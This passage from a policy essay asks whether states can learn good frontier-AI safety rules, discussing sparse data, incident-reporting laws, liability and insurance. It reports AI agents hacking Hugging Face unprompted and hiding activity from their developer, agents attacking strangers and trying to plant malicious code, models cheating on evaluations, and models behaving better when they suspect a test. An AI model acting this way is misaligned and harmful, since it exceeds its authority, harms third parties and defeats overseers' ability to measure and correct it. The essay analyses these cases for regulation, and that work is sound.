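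Prior beliefs also have more influence when there is little evidence. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people respond to rare events with wishful thinking and reliance on what they already believed, and are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. A legislator who thinks AI risk is exaggerated can dismiss the first catastrophe as a freak accident, while one who thinks the risk is large can attribute a decade without a catastrophe to luck. Both can be reasonable, because neither observation should change an estimate of the risk very much.

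### Disasters that leave nobody to learn

Competition can select among rules only if somebody survives a failure and chooses differently. A large enough catastrophe would prevent this, and some philosophers think it would also distort what people can infer from the past.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates from history will understate how often such events happen, because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Their main example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in each million years and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption in a million years, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would therefore remain on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance is one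 in two, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap is larger for events that are harder to survive.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and to an argument about particle accelerators. Some physicists had reasoned that accelerators are safe because natural cosmic rays have hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would be here to report it if the rays had destroyed them. They add that it is generally hard to learn much from the distant past about most man-made dangers, including AI.

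Several critics reject the correction. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does so tentatively, and Thomas gives a fuller argument. He thinks humanity's long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and that this evidence cancels the supposed bias.

Suppose 10,000 planets each have a one in two chance of an eruption every million years, and another 10,000 have a one in eleven chance. After 11 million years, about 5 of the first group and 386 of the second will have had exactly one eruption and still have people alive. Someone who finds one eruption in her planet's last 11 million years should therefore think the lower rate far more likely, even though she could not have found an eruption that killed everyone.

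Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, who was never in danger, studying Earth's history alongside an Earthling named Jack. They have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think the estimate should depend on how many people would exist under each possibility, and Thomas acknowledges that his treatment of this point is controversial. Others still accept the bias but think it is modest. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that correcting for it would shorten Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. The paper's greater concern is that a small human disturbance could trigger a long-overdue catastrophe.

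The critics seem to me to have the stronger case, but even if they are right, that does little to help competition between states find good rules. If survival counts as evidence, it counts only as much as any other record without failures, and six years without a failure at five developers don't rule out a rate of 10 percent per developer per year. A correct estimate also can't replace the missing feedback, because if a lax rule leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone, no state is left to drop the rule. If a smaller catastrophe destroyed one state's government and its regulator's files, other states could learn from it, provided the same model had not harmed them too.

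Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical danger for anyone comparing safety rules. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This proves nothing about the diet, because he chose only people who were still alive. The result would be impressive if he had chosen them at random when they were young. Likewise, a study of frontier developers still in business in 2036 would leave out any that a disaster had bankrupted, so researchers should list the companies now and follow all of them.

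### How bad the worst case could be

Legislators also need to know how large a catastrophe could be, and past experience is an even poorer guide to this. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that we cannot learn enough about the probabilities of extreme events from any finite record, because such events seldom appear in it.

His argument depends on how people estimate spread. If outcomes follow a bell curve and people know exactly how widely they vary, very bad outcomes are extremely unlikely. The chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is about one in 3.5 million. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and it may be wider than it looks. Allowing for this gives a distribution called Student's *t*, which has fatter tails, meaning that the chance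 of an extreme outcome falls more slowly as the outcome gets worse. With ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to about ten observations, the chance of the same outcome is one in 3,700, nearly a thousand times higher. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number turns the distribution into a bell curve.

In Weitzman's model, the tail is so fat that people would, in theory, give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. He avoids this absurd result by capping how much society would pay to prevent the end of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody can measure. He calls his climate figures, such as a 1 percent chance that warming will eventually exceed 20°C, extremely crude. His later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), calls it implausible that such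 events would make little difference to an economic analysis of climate change. The claim that we can't learn the shape of the tail from experience is much more robust than the infinite result, because it doesn't depend on the cap.

The same problem would arise with AI even if regulators had plenty of smaller incidents to study. For example, there might be 100 AI incidents a year that each do at least $1 million of damage, with larger incidents becoming rarer according to a power law, a common pattern for disasters. If the law's exponent is 1, an incident ten times as large is a tenth as common, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. But 100 incidents are only enough to place the exponent between about 0.8 and 1.2, and across that range the yearly chance runs from one in 630 to one in 160,000. Legislators who accepted the higher chance might sensibly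 spend 250 times as much on prevention as legislators who used the same data but accepted the lower one.

### Where experience teaches more

The problem is much smaller for harms that happen fairly often in total. Rezende reports annual failure rates of 0.74 percent for banks that had switched supervisors and 0.27 percent for banks that hadn't, which are as low as the rates in the AI example. Detecting the difference takes about 3,600 bank-years in each group, or one year of data if each group has 3,600 banks. With five frontier developers in each group, it would take more than 700 years.

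A few developers are enough to compare two rules if incidents are frequent. If developers average four serious incidents a year under one rule and two under another, twelve developer-years under each will usually reveal the difference. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* explains that people study near misses for the same reason, because near misses are numerous enough for statistics when accidents are not. But a rule that reduces small incidents may not reduce catastrophes by the same proportion.

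Large differences between rules are easier to detect. Thirty developer-years without a failure barely distinguish an annual failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, but they favour a rate of 0.1 percent over one of 10 percent by 23 to 1. A clean record can therefore be strong evidence that a rule isn't terrible, even if it can't show whether the rule is good or mediocre.

A single catastrophe can also discredit an optimistic claim. Suppose a developer says its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is one in 10,000 and a critic says it is one in ten. If at least one catastrophe happens within thirty developer-years, the odds shift towards the critic's estimate by a factor of about 320. Some people would say societies usually learn about new technologies this way. That may work for a catastrophe that barely meets the legal definition, but it would be a poor plan for one that kills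 millions.

Knowing how a disaster would happen helps the most. Ćirković and colleagues point out that astronomers can estimate the chance of a black hole hitting the Earth without any record of collisions, because they know roughly how many stars and black holes are nearby and how they move. Engineers can often make similar estimates by breaking a disaster into steps.

For instance, thieves might have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a developer's model weights. If 10 percent of thefts led to a major attack, and 20 percent of those attacks got past the defenders, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 percent. A security rule that halved thefts would halve this chance too. Detecting the drop in thefts would take about 900 developer-years under each rule, compared with 47,000 for the drop in catastrophes.

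Nine hundred developer-years is still far too long to wait, so regulators would have to rely mostly on security engineers, who can test defenses without waiting for a real attack. States that know this much can choose a good rule without competing to discover it. But their calculation covers only the listed steps, so it would miss a catastrophe that began some other way, such as with a model copying itself out of the laboratory.

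## Whether near misses, incident reports and tests can replace failures

A thief who copies a developer's model weights usually causes no disaster, but the theft makes one possible. Safety engineers call such an event a precursor. Regulators can count precursors instead of waiting for catastrophes, because

*catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor escalates*

Suppose developers have 100 precursors a year under one rule and 70 under another, and one precursor in 10,000 escalates into a catastrophe. Chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 13, less than half the expected gap of 30. A regulator would have a 64 percent chance of detecting the gap after one year and an 80 percent chance after a year and a half. If she counted only catastrophes, she would need nearly 15,000 years to have the same 80 percent chance.

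When comparing two safety rules, near misses and other precursors can replace failures only if they are equally likely to escalate under both rules and people count them the same way. Nuclear regulators and airlines have struggled to meet these conditions for almost fifty years.

### Reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979 to find events that could have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that plants must report certain failures and that staff screen every report. If an event looks serious, staff use a computer model of that plant to calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. For a broken component, they calculate how much the fault raised that chance while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the figure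 is at least one in a million.

In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power and shut down, and its backup generators started. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) put the chance of core damage at four in a million. Plants filed 165 reports that year. NRC staff dismissed 141 at the first screening and analysed the other 24, of which nine were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor, a failed generator that the plant had not reported.

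Pooling the reports lets regulators notice patterns that staff at a single plant would miss. Hunter counts 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, which ties the programme's record. Precursors of all kinds totalled 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest for any ten-year period.

The number of events is a poor guide to the risk, however. Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the risk. If the industry had prevented half of the other 72, the number of events would have fallen by 49 percent but the risk by only about 18 percent.

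Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors, and takes this as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. But 74 events in ten years are too few to show much more than that nothing has gone badly wrong. The NRC could reliably detect a change between the first five years and the last five only if the number of events had roughly doubled or halved.

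Aviation adopted a different kind of reporting after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn about confusing charts, badly marked runways and similar hazards.

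NASA cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise could mean more danger or just more pilots writing in. Confidential reports are good for discovering hazards nobody had thought of, but they can't show which of two rules is safer. To compare rules, a legislator would need something closer to the nuclear system, with mandatory reports and an estimate of how dangerous each event was.

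### What California, New York and Illinois count

The three state laws on frontier AI make reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
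- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The first three kinds require that harm has already happened, and only the fourth covers near misses. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, although a regulator would want to count such precursors.

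New York and Illinois use much the same categories as California but set shorter deadlines. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), finds that New York's law departs markedly from California's on several points, including the deadline. California and New York both give developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and so does Illinois, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

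| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline after discovery | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | 2028 | January 2029 |

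The last two dates in the table come from weaker sources. New York's is from an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and Illinois's is from Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. No state has published a summary yet.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an incident report in New York must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four things. None of these items measures how close the incident came to a catastrophe, which the NRC calculates for every event it analyses.

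California also lets members of the public report incidents, through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summary will combine them without naming developers, so readers won't learn which models pose the threats it describes (CalMatters, 2025). Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does pilots. But the California attorney general, who can seek fines under the same law, may pass a developer's report to the Legislature or the federal government, so a developer has less protection than a pilot who reports to NASA.

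### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without being told to. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. The California Attorney General, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

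OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the first three categories did not apply.

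It is less clear whether the fourth category applied. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The agents also hid some of their activity from OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the category applied if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the law covered the most closely studied AI incident so far, even with far more information than a short plain statement would contain.

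Much of that information came from outsiders OpenAI had invited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI could redact the report, but the team writes that it noted any important redaction. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, adds that OpenAI suggested further changes and that the team did not check OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the team to look only at July 7 to 13, while Mission Local gives a period of 18 days. According to Mission Local, the team also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A legislator would need to know both to judge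 a safety rule.

Later that month, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including a failed attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed the activity on July 28, about three days after the agents began, and stopped them within roughly an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties, then published its findings. In this case, a government body learned of the problem first-hand because it was running the test.

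Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report them, because nobody was hurt and the agents had deceived strangers rather than Anthropic. California's first summary will therefore probably omit both incidents, and anyone who judged SB 53 by that summary could conclude that little happened in the summer of 2026.

Neither incident helps a legislator compare safety rules. OpenAI's main American competitors were also under California's law, so there was no similar developer outside that law to compare OpenAI with. The British incident is evidence about the models and AISI's precautions, but AISI was testing the models rather than enforcing a rule on their developers.

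AISI's 122 test runs allow a comparison between models. They included 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents took unauthorised actions in nine of the Mythos runs (21 percent) and one of the GPT runs (3 percent). If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in fifty times. The evidence is weaker than that because the runs were not fully independent, as some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. Still, four days of testing provided more evidence about how the two models differ than decades without a catastrophe would.

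### How counts and test scores mislead

A state that requires reports can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Suppose developers in a strict state have 70 near misses a year and report 80 percent of them, while developers in a lax state have 100 and report 20 percent. Legislators elsewhere would see 56 near misses in the strict state and 20 in the lax one, and might wrongly copy the lax state's rule.

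Incident counts can change quickly when reporting changes. Published incidents rose sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because old ones were coming to light. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had no such incidents. Within weeks, Meta disclosed one. Mission Local also describes a Reuters story that linked OpenAI's agents to an incident in May.

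Developers also have some control over how many incidents they find. The deadlines in the state laws run from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have had a cleaner record than a competitor whose security team caught a smaller problem.

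Once a number affects a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to improve the number even if safety doesn't improve. A developer could reduce its count of near misses by fixing a security weakness, but it could also do so by classifying an incident as part of a test. It could raise a test score by training its next model on situations similar to those in a well-known evaluation. Models sometimes try to raise their own scores too. LawAI, a legal research organisation, quotes METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

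Even an honest count of near misses can fall while the danger rises. Suppose near misses drop from 100 to 70 a year, but more capable models double the chance that one escalates into a catastrophe, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. The expected number of catastrophes rises 40 percent, from 0.01 to 0.014 a year. The NRC can account for such changes because it knows how the reactors it regulates work and which safety systems remain after a failure. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's attack on one company could lead to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. AISI writes that in several of its cases only human vigilance separated failure from success, but it can't say how often that vigilance would fail.

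Unlike a reactor, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. If a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it thinks the situation is real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a test half the time, testers will measure a rate of 10 percent. If its successor is no safer but suspects a test 90 percent of the time, they will measure 2 percent, and it will look five times safer.

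In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the situation from July. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said they were in a test, so they may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less. This weakens the reassuring explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the scenario was fictional, though it may not have believed the testers.

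Car makers have exploited the same weakness in testing. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Its cars passed for years, until researchers at West Virginia University measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing an AI agent under real conditions would be difficult, because a realistic test of whether it attacks strangers may put real strangers at risk.

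### Common definitions, audits and outside tests

If every state counted the same events, differences in reporting rules would no longer distort comparisons. California, New York and Illinois already define reportable events in nearly identical ways, but their definitions leave out most near misses. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to cover models still in training or evaluation.

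OpenAI proposed counting conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the main British incident, in which the agents' aim was to persuade people to accept bad code, not to steal secrets. A definition based on one incident can easily miss later ones of a different kind. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead places incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and what it did to conceal this. Both July incidents would score high, whatever the agents' aims. But the scales measure how badly an agent behaved, not how likely its behaviour was to lead to a catastrophe.

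Auditors could correct for missing reports by making a second count. Suppose a developer reports 40 near misses, and an auditor who searches its logs independently finds 20, of which 10 are among the 40. This suggests that the developer caught about half of all its near misses, so the true total would be about 80. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of the next catch are marked. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to find, such as those in which a model concealed the evidence well.

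The Illinois audit will cover the reporting rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor will check only for incidents that the law requires companies to report, so a theft of weights that hurt nobody would be missing from both the developer's reports and the auditor's list of omissions.

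Tests by outsiders avoid most problems with reporting, because the tester can run the same test on every model and keep its contents secret. A tester needs about 200 independent runs of each model to tell one that misbehaves in 20 percent of runs from one that misbehaves in 10 percent. This is much more practical than waiting for catastrophes, but the result applies only to the behaviour tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models for sabotage, with no confirmed case. Less than four months later, newer models at the same institute targeted strangers on the internet, which the earlier test was not designed to detect.

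Outsiders also depend on companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thanks them for more access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had allowed, and recommends that the whole industry adopt regular assessments. But the four companies took part voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a model, but not to involve them.

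Even if testers had full access and found that one developer's models misbehaved half as often as another's, a legislator would learn which developer to worry about but not which rule to copy. To judge a rule's effect, she would need to compare developers subject to it with similar developers outside it, and the Illinois audit requirement will leave few developers outside it. Comparing test results from before and after the audits begin could also mislead her, because the newer models may be better at recognising tests.

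## Whether insurance, liability and private regulators can price the risk

Share prices reflect what investors think of a state's company law, but tests of AI models produce no price. Legislators could get a similar price for AI safety rules only from people who lose money when those rules fail. A developer's owners would lose money if victims could sue the company, insurers would if they had agreed to pay the victims, and private inspectors would if their licences depended on how safe their clients turned out to be.

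### A company can lose only what it is worth

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to prevent any harm that is cheaper to prevent than to pay for. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this incentive weakens when the harm could exceed what the person or company responsible can pay. Someone with $50,000 can't pay more than $50,000, so he takes no more care to avoid a $5 million accident than a $50,000 one. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. The usual example is an uninsured driver, but even one of the world's most valuable companies is judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it can pay for.

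Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, a fifth of the total. A safety measure that halved the chance would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but save the owners at most $500 million, so they would reject it if it cost $1 billion a year. Their expected loss is probably lower still, because a court would first have to trace the harm to the company.

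The ceiling matters less for smaller disasters. This company could pay in full for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the state laws, because that is a thousandth of its value.

Shavell also found that the legal test for liability matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for every harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs $800 million a year. Under strict liability it saves the owners $500 million, so they skip it. Under a negligence rule it frees them from the whole $1 billion in expected liability, so they pay for it. A judgment-proof company therefore takes more care under a negligence rule, but only if the judge knows what adequate care is, and a judge who knew that could tell legislators which safety rule to adopt.

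A developer's share price could reflect part of a rule's benefit. If investors believed that a rule halved the risk, they would expect it to save the owners $500 million a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, that saving is worth $10 billion, or 1 percent of the company's value. The studies of companies that moved their charters found an average gain of about that size, but they averaged hundreds of moves. With five listed developers, and shares as volatile as those of the companies now moving to Texas and Nevada, a researcher could reliably detect only effects of about 3.6 percent or more. Investors also know no more than anyone else about whether the rule halves the risk.

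Market prices can't measure the risk that AI will bring down civilisation, because a trader who bet correctly on that outcome would have nobody to collect from. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock warning for a share offering, in which the company says it can't guarantee that its products won't cause such a collapse.

### Charging for the warning

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes collecting the money early. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he starts from the problem that a lawsuit is useless after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. But the same carelessness may first cause a smaller accident that the company can afford. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in the smaller case, to reflect the larger risk that nobody could insure. American courts usually reserve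 punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and he would drop that requirement here. In simplified form, the sum is

*punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × harm the company couldn't pay ÷ chance of a warning accident*

The trillion-dollar developer couldn't pay for $4 trillion of the harm. At a 0.1 percent annual chance of catastrophe, that is an expected $4 billion a year. If its carelessness causes a smaller accident about once in ten years, damages of $40 billion per accident would add an average of $4 billion a year to the owners' expected loss of $1 billion, so they would face the full $5 billion. This works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If they came once in 1,000 years, the damages would have to be $4 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either.

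The jury would need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Estimates can easily differ by a factor of 250, as in the earlier example of a power law fitted to 100 incidents. With that much uncertainty, the right damages could be anywhere from $160 million to $40 billion.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be lawful, and that a state generally can't punish conduct outside its borders. An accident that did $20 million of damage would therefore normally support less than $200 million in punitive damages. Weil's supporters can point to an older case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done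 far more harm.

I worry more that a developer expecting a $40 billion bill for a small accident would have a strong reason to hide it, and regulators would lose the reports they need most. Pilots, by contrast, can usually report their mistakes without a penalty.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face seeks to make OpenAI pay, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument relies heavily on the attack as a warning of what could happen next. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a community, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He argues in the complaint that people who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from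 AI companies' unsafe experiments. The press release on the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office 2026), opens with the same point.

None of the remedies depends on how likely a catastrophe was. Civil penalties under California's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. The profits OpenAI would have to give up depend on what it gained by being careless. An accountant can estimate what a company saved on security staff without knowing the odds of disaster, so this amount is easier to calculate than Weil's damages. But giving up the profits only returns the owners to where they would have been. If they expect the state to catch them half the time, they can still expect to profit from carelessness.

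The investigation produced information that California's reporting law had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To charge for each loss of control, a court would need to know how often such events escalate. If one in 100,000 led to $5 trillion of harm, each would have an expected cost of $50 million, but if one in ten million did, the figure would be $500,000.

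The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued five developers under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want an injunction, not damages. If they won, a judge would in effect set a safety rule for all five companies.

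Suits about everyday harm to users come closer to setting a price, because the injuries are numerous and the victims can testify. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking damages, surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued separately in October. Having eight courts apply different states' laws to similar facts could be a useful experiment in liability, although Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share lawyers and large identical passages. These cases concern harm from chatbots, and a legislator could learn little about the chance of a catastrophe even from a precise price for that harm.

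### How an insurer polices its clients

When an insurer covers a developer's liability, the developer has less reason to be careful because the insurer bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's own efforts to prevent losses more than make up for it. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with an interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research.

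Insurers can charge riskier clients more, and make each client pay the first part of any loss. They can inspect, require particular precautions, and refuse to pay if the client broke the terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $20 million a year and offers $5 million off if no single employee can copy a model's weights. If the precaution costs $3 million, the developer saves $2 million by adopting it, even if its managers think theft is impossible.

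For insurance to reduce harm, Trout argues, something must already be making companies careless. Customers partly solve the problem of products that hurt their own users, because they stop buying. They do much less about large accidents that hurt bystanders, so insurers have more to correct there. In frontier AI he finds several causes of carelessness besides judgment-proofness:

- Safety research costs money up front, and rivals benefit from the results.
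- Developers are racing for market share.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

The insurer must also be able to see what its clients do. Shavell showed in a 2005 article that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe how careful those companies are. Trout adds that the type of client, the risk, the insurer and the market structure all matter. Critics he cites describe insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking and hiding information to avoid liability.

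He therefore proposes a monopoly for frontier AI, in which one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by the companies it covers), would insure the few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that such an insurer would form without a law requiring the cover. He also wants the law to bar pure captives (insurers owned by a single client), because a developer that insures itself has transferred no risk. He thinks a broad requirement with shallow cover would work worse.

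Competition between insurers would favor those that underestimate the risk. Suppose three insurers estimate a developer's yearly risk at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 percent, and the true figure is 0.1 percent. The developer buys from the insurer with the lowest estimate. If five developers all do the same, that insurer will wait an average of 200 years for a claim that shows its estimate was too low, and until then it will look like the best-run company in the industry. A monopoly avoids this problem, but leaves no other insurers' prices to compare with its own.

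Insurance doesn't greatly increase the amount of harm that liability can cover either. At the end of 2024, reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital worldwide to cover all the risks they insured, far too little to pay for $5 trillion of harm. They could pay for a $1 billion disaster, but a trillion-dollar developer could do that without insurance. Compulsory insurance would make more difference for small developers, which couldn't pay even $1 billion, and for overconfident ones, whose premiums would reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than their own.

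### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January, its forms have let insurers remove generative AI from general liability cover, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude the risk. Two months later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the market had no clear standard, that most policies didn't mention AI, and that claims could end in dispute. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty"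 (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting enough coverage. Anthropic disclosed in its October share-offering documents that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

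An exclusion is a kind of price signal, since the insurer won't cover the risk at any price the client would pay. But insurers exclude AI whether or not anyone has audited the developer, so exclusions can't help legislators choose between rules. They may push legislators towards weaker rules, as the insurance shortage of the 1980s did when states rushed to weaken directors' liability. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for CSIS, Allen (2026) fears that insurers' withdrawal will slow the use of AI and proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market.

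### Pricing what has hardly ever happened

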